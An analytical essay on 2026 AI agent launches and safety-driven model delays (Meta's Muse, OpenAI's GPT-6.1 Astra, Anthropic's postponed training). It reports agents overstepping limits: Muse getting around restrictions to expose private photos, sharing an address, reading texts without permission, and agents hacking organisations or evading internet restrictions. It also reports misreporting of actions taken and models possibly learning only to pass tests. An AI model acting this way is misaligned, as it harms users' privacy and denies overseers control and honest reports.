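Employees were still finding serious flaws during the week of the launch. Paul describes one case in which an employee asked Muse to identify toys in pictures from a child's birthday party, and it got around its restrictions and exposed a person's private iCloud photos. Another employee asked it to watch for tickets that sell out quickly, but it stopped refreshing the page after about 15 minutes and sometimes turned off the monitoring for no apparent reason. Someone else, however, found it so useful for travel arrangements that it became "the third participant" on a three-week honeymoon.

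After the launch, Muse gave a user's address to a Facebook Marketplace seller without permission. It also read another user's private text messages without permission and then mentioned what it had learned. Based on Meta's description, Sentinel must have approved the message containing the address. A second agent is a useful defence, but it can also misjudge what the user would want.

The Indian Express called these "only a few safety hiccups", but the number of publicly known incidents is weak evidence of how often Muse makes such mistakes, because 1.8 million people were using it every day. If one user in 100,000 suffered a privacy error each day (an invented rate), there would be 18 errors a day and more than 500 a month. Most would never reach a journalist, and many users wouldn't notice them.

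### Did competition weaken the safeguards or pay for them?

There is a reasonable case that competition leads companies to invest in safety. Observer argues that as AI models become more alike, companies will compete for permission to act on people's behalf, which makes trust valuable. Meta particularly needed trust. Weeks before launching Muse, it had agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle lawsuits alleging that its platforms harmed children, without admitting wrongdoing. It costs money to give every user a private computer and run a second agent to check the first, but few people would connect their email to a Meta product without these protections.

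The similarity between Muse and Dots supports this. Meta advertised Muse as having protections "that no other agent provides". Three weeks later, OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) described protected workspaces, secure sign-ins and a separate check on actions. OpenAI could hardly have designed all of that in response to Muse in three weeks, just as it couldn't have built the whole agent in that time. More likely, both companies had concluded that customers would want these protections.

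Instinct's growth is evidence on the other side. The startup had disclosed less than Meta about its security, but the company says about 40% of its users connected a credit card within three weeks. People apparently don't insist on published evidence before they trust an agent with money. They can see whether an agent asks before buying something, but not how often it resists a hidden instruction, so companies have more to gain from making agents ask permission than from making them resist hidden instructions.

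If the three people who described the August meeting are right, competition also cut short the testing of Muse. Meta could build Sentinel sooner by buying servers and hiring engineers, but testers would still need weeks to find rare failures, such as an agent changing a password without being asked. Competition could therefore improve Muse's design while leaving Meta less time to test it.

The postponed encryption is a less worrying sign of haste. Meta launched Muse without an encrypted version that would stop the company itself from seeing users' data, and promised one by the end of the year. One would expect a hurried company to launch before an important feature was ready. But this encryption protects users from Meta, not from malicious emails, so launching without it did not make prompt injection easier.

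Competition also affects how much an agent is allowed to do once it is on sale. Ambrosino told Big Technology that many agents for office work "nerf" (weaken) things that coding agents can just do, and that OpenAI was trying to avoid this with ChatGPT Work. In January 2025, when OpenAI had few direct rivals, it made Operator refuse many harmless requests. By July 2026 it was competing with Claude Cowork, and it relied more on asking the user for permission. Fewer refusals make the agent more useful, but its safety then depends more on people reading each request before approving it.

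## What do the model releases withheld over safety in 2026 show?

On 28 September 2026, the day before it introduced Dots, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Two months later, Anthropic said it had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. Both companies cited safety. These decisions are only indirect evidence about the agent launches of 2024 and 2025, because they involved models rather than agents and neither company was trailing a startup. But they do show how much a lab will give up when it publicly cites safety, and what prompts it to do so.

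### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

GPT-6.1 Astra was better than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, at finishing difficult tasks without human help, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished by Mint. It also wrote better and showed less "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes hard. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was less honest about which actions it had and hadn't taken, and worse at staying within its authority. She said it would press on without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

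Suppose a user asks an agent to compare van hire prices. An agent with the first fault might say it checked five companies when it had checked two. An agent with the second might book a van without being asked.

Jain described a trade-off between the improvement and the faults. OpenAI wants a model to keep trying when it meets an obstacle, but a more persistent model may also find a way around obstacles such as a missing permission.

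Researchers raised the concerns during internal testing. The Journal attributes the decision only to the company and names no executive who made it.

Sam Altman avoided the subject of the shelved model in his keynote speech the next day, but told questioners that OpenAI was investing more in the safety and monitoring of agents, according to CityNews' *Altman unveils 'always-on' AI agent after OpenAI shelves model over safety concerns* (2026). He told CNBC that the model was slightly worse on some safety tests and that the decision to shelve it was closer to an excess of caution, according to Reporter.gr's *Άλτμαν*, a Greek report on the interview. He also said that he saw no great danger in the model and that OpenAI had made such decisions before.

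If Altman was right, OpenAI gave up a planned launch over a small regression, which showed more caution than withholding a plainly dangerous model would. But he was presenting an always-on agent to customers that day and had good reason to play down the problem. Outsiders can't tell how small it was. Andrea Baronchelli, a complexity scientist quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, said the available information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

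OpenAI also kept selling GPT-6 Astra and built Dots on it. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, OpenAI had announced on 3 September that GPT-6 Astra reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it could find new security flaws and develop attacks without step-by-step human help. On the day OpenAI withheld the successor, the UK AI Security Institute published simulations in which GPT-6 Astra carried out cyberattacks at significantly higher rates than two earlier OpenAI models, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026). OpenAI withheld a model that did worse than GPT-6 Astra on some tests, but GPT-6 Astra was not an especially demanding standard.

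### Anthropic's postponed training run

Anthropic delayed its next model much earlier in development, moving the start of pretraining from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of making a model, in which it learns general abilities from a large dataset. Chief executive Dario Amodei announced the delay on 30 November in an essay that also called for new laws on AI.

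*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) described the six weeks as a delay in releasing a model, but Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* shows that Anthropic postponed pretraining and, as a separate step, paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its classifiers for detecting misuse. It also limited its employees' use of one model while it strengthened monitoring.

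Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* reports that Amodei wrote that the pretraining delay was "primarily in order to give us time" to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, from theft. He said that no incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

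Anthropic had already moved dozens of people to security, alignment and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. It had also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Even a company with no interest in safety would want some of this work done, to stop rivals from stealing its most valuable product, so the transfers to alignment are better evidence of caution.

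Outsiders can't easily verify the delay. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile commentary by Tech Trenches, points out that Anthropic is the only source for both the old and new dates. It also found that Anthropic had already disclosed the delay on 26 October, as a business risk in its share-listing documents. Anthropic wrote there that the delay was "more than a month" and was meant to protect against theft. Tech Trenches accuses the company of presenting the same delay to investors as a risk and to everyone else as leadership.

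But the earlier disclosure makes the delay more credible because, as Tech Trenches concedes, a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. A list of business risks is also an unusual place for a company to promote itself.

### What the delays cost

By withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI lost one planned launch and a few weeks of offering a better model. The research group Epoch AI had results for the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, by 17 November. If GPT-6.1 Astra would otherwise have come out in October, customers waited at most 17 to 47 days longer for an improved Astra, depending on the October release date.

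OpenAI's competitors released several models in that period. Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the day OpenAI announced its decision, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures*, and followed it with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

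OpenAI had ways to limit its losses from withholding GPT-6.1 Astra. The next day it released GPT-6.1 Sol, which it said came close to GPT-6 Astra in programming and computer use at a fifth of the price, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Najpotężniejsza AI okazała się zbyt nieprzewidywalna. OpenAI ma plan B*. OpenAI also planned to keep GPT-6.1 Astra's base and train it further for later GPT-6 models, Asianet Newsable reports. Most of the money it spent on the model was therefore not wasted.

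How much money a lab loses by delaying a release depends on what competitors do. Willison (2026) quoted an argument in June that labs recover much of a frontier model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink. Suppose a new model would earn an extra $100 million a week for 16 weeks, until a competitor matched it (both figures are invented). If the lab launched six weeks late and the competitor launched on schedule, the lab would lose $600 million, or 37.5% of the total. If the competitor was also six weeks late, the lab might lose very little.

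Amodei called Anthropic's six weeks "very substantial" because the race is so close. He said that only a few months usually separate the leading American labs, and that their lead over Chinese developers is rarely more than six to 12 months. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead and 12% to 23% of a lead of six to 12 months.

The evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that rate, the models improve about as much in six weeks as they did in 12 weeks in 2025.

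Anthropic will probably lose less than that, because its smaller-scale research continues. Amodei expects this research to recover some of the delay but by no means all of it, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Any lost sales will start only when the model would otherwise have launched, so the final cost is still unknown.

Anthropic's share price rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, which makes it hard to argue that announcing the delay hurt the company. The rise is a poor measure of how investors valued the delay, though, because the prospectus had already mentioned the delay and index funds had to buy the stock that day as MSCI added it to its global indexes.

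### The earlier record

The labs have publicly held back few models for safety, and the known examples from 2024 and 2025 are minor.

| Model | Held back | For how long | Stated concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Claude | Summer 2022 | Until March 2023 | Starting a race; more safety testing |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | About a week | Help with biological weapons |
| Claude Mythos | February 2026 | About four months | Too dangerous for the public |
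| GPT-6.1 Astra | September 2026 | Never released; next version within about seven weeks | Dishonesty; exceeding its authority |
| Anthropic's next model | November 2026 | At least six weeks, before training | Theft of weights; alignment |

In February 2025, Anthropic's safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to launch, might help people make biological weapons. Competitors were rushing to release their own models, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion, but he ordered more tests. After almost a week, the team concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays reporting by Bloomberg.

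Anthropic introduced Claude Code alongside that model, so the tests may have delayed the agent too. But that delay would account for only about 2% of the 11 months between Devin and Claude Code.

Three months later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 as a Level 3 model. In 2023 it had committed to define its Level 4 safeguards before reaching Level 3, but Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that it hadn't fully done so. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. It did apply Level 3 protections as a precaution, but it had changed a rule that might have delayed a launch.

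In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "at many points" given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. The strongest evidence for this is the Mythos delay. In an October post relayed by Tech Trenches, he said the wait from February to June had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". But the record better fits the view of the blogger TheZvi, who judges in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes is forced to act.

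### Was GPT-6.1 Astra simply a bad product?

An agent that misreports its work is less useful as well as less safe. If a programmer asks it to fix a bug and it falsely reports that every test passed, the programmer may ship broken software. Once customers know this can happen, they have to check all its work, which removes much of the benefit of using an agent. Baronchelli compared releasing such a model to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail, which no sensible carmaker would do even if it cared only about money.

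This is a good reason to doubt that OpenAI's decision was purely altruistic. But GPT-6.1 Astra was not immature in the way the 2023 models were. It completed more of its tasks than the model already on sale, and a company thinking only about sales might have released it with a warning, as OpenAI did with Atlas. The decision seems to reflect both caution and concern about quality, though nobody outside OpenAI can say how much each mattered.

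### Pressure from the public, the courts and investors

Recent incidents had embarrassed both labs. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, and Anthropic disclosed that Claude had hacked three organisations. Meta and Google later reported similar intrusions, according to the timeline in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got around its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. OpenAI paused training on its most capable models, though GPT-6.1 Astra wasn't one of them.

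OpenAI announced its decision on the same day that it apologised for its handling of unauthorised access to Australian government websites. A day later, its president, Greg Brockman, was at the White House as six leading AI companies signed an accord promising to police themselves. Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks, and releasing a model that OpenAI had found less honest in its own tests would have helped the state's case.

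Political pressure also favored release. President Trump called fears that AI could endanger humanity a "hoax", and the investor David Sacks said the warnings were "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. OpenAI could have found powerful allies for a launch, but it had more to fear from another incident, which might have brought lawsuits and stricter rules.

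The developer Reece (2026), in *GPT-6.1 delayed, DevDay expectations*, guessed from Jain's interview that OpenAI had coordinated the story with the Journal so that nobody would expect the model at the next day's conference. That seems likely, but it explains the timing of the announcement rather than why OpenAI withheld the model.

Anthropic's fundraising is another reason for suspicion. The company raised $81 billion by selling shares on 19 November, 11 days before the essay was published. Tech Trenches argues that Anthropic's warnings about AI tend to come near product launches and fundraising. However, Anthropic had decided on the delay by 26 October, so the essay's timing is evidence about its publicity rather than its decision to delay.

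The delay also supported Amodei's campaign for legislation. He said Anthropic's voluntary steps demonstrated its belief in the principles he wanted made law. Brivael Le Pogam, a startup founder quoted by Freedom Bunker, objects that established labs can afford to comply with such rules more easily than newcomers. If the law passed, the benefit to Anthropic might make up for the delay, so the delay is weaker evidence of caution than the six weeks alone would suggest.

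### What outside experts wanted

The researchers who reacted to OpenAI's decision mostly welcomed it, but none thought voluntary restraint was enough. Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance initiative at Oxford, called for independent oversight of how companies make such decisions. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield said that the more AI companies talk about slowing down, "the less change we see", and wanted governments to set enforceable rules.

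Barez also warned that training a model to do better on the tests where a problem appeared doesn't necessarily remove the cause. GPT-6.2 Astra followed within about seven weeks, and in that time OpenAI might have fixed the underlying fault or only taught the model to pass the tests.

### A standing habit or a new one?

For OpenAI, the evidence points mostly to caution prompted by the incidents of 2026. In July 2025 it released ChatGPT agent even though it did slightly worse than Operator on some safety tests. In September 2026 it withheld a model that Altman described as only slightly worse on some safety tests. The tests were different, so the two regressions may not have been equally serious. But between those decisions OpenAI's agents broke into another company, after which a small decline in how well a model kept to its limits was much harder to excuse.

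Amodei attributes his change of mind partly to the same events. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that he had become convinced "over the last few months" that labs must slow the improvement of their models. His reasons were that AI was speeding up its own development and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He thought slowing down had "made little sense" in 2023, when models couldn't yet act coherently as agents.

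In 2023, Anthropic's chief executive saw little to gain from slowing AI development as a whole, which makes it harder to use the 2026 delays to explain why the company had no agent in 2023. The company could still have worried then about a product leaking a customer's emails.

Anthropic already had a habit of caution before the incidents of July 2026. It had held back its first chatbot in 2022, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025, and Mythos, mainly over concerns about a race between labs and the misuse of powerful models. None of those cases involved the main danger of early browser agents, which was that a web page could hijack a well-meaning user's agent.

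OpenAI's decision is more relevant to agents, because the model it withheld had acted without permission. Yet the company launched Dots the next day on the older model, so its new caution delayed the better model but not the agent. The public record is also much clearer than for any early agent. It includes the fact that the model was finished, the month planned for its launch and the kinds of test on which it had done badly. There is no similar public account of a lab shelving a finished browser agent in 2023 or 2024. A lab that did so might have kept quiet, since few people were then asking for proof of restraint.
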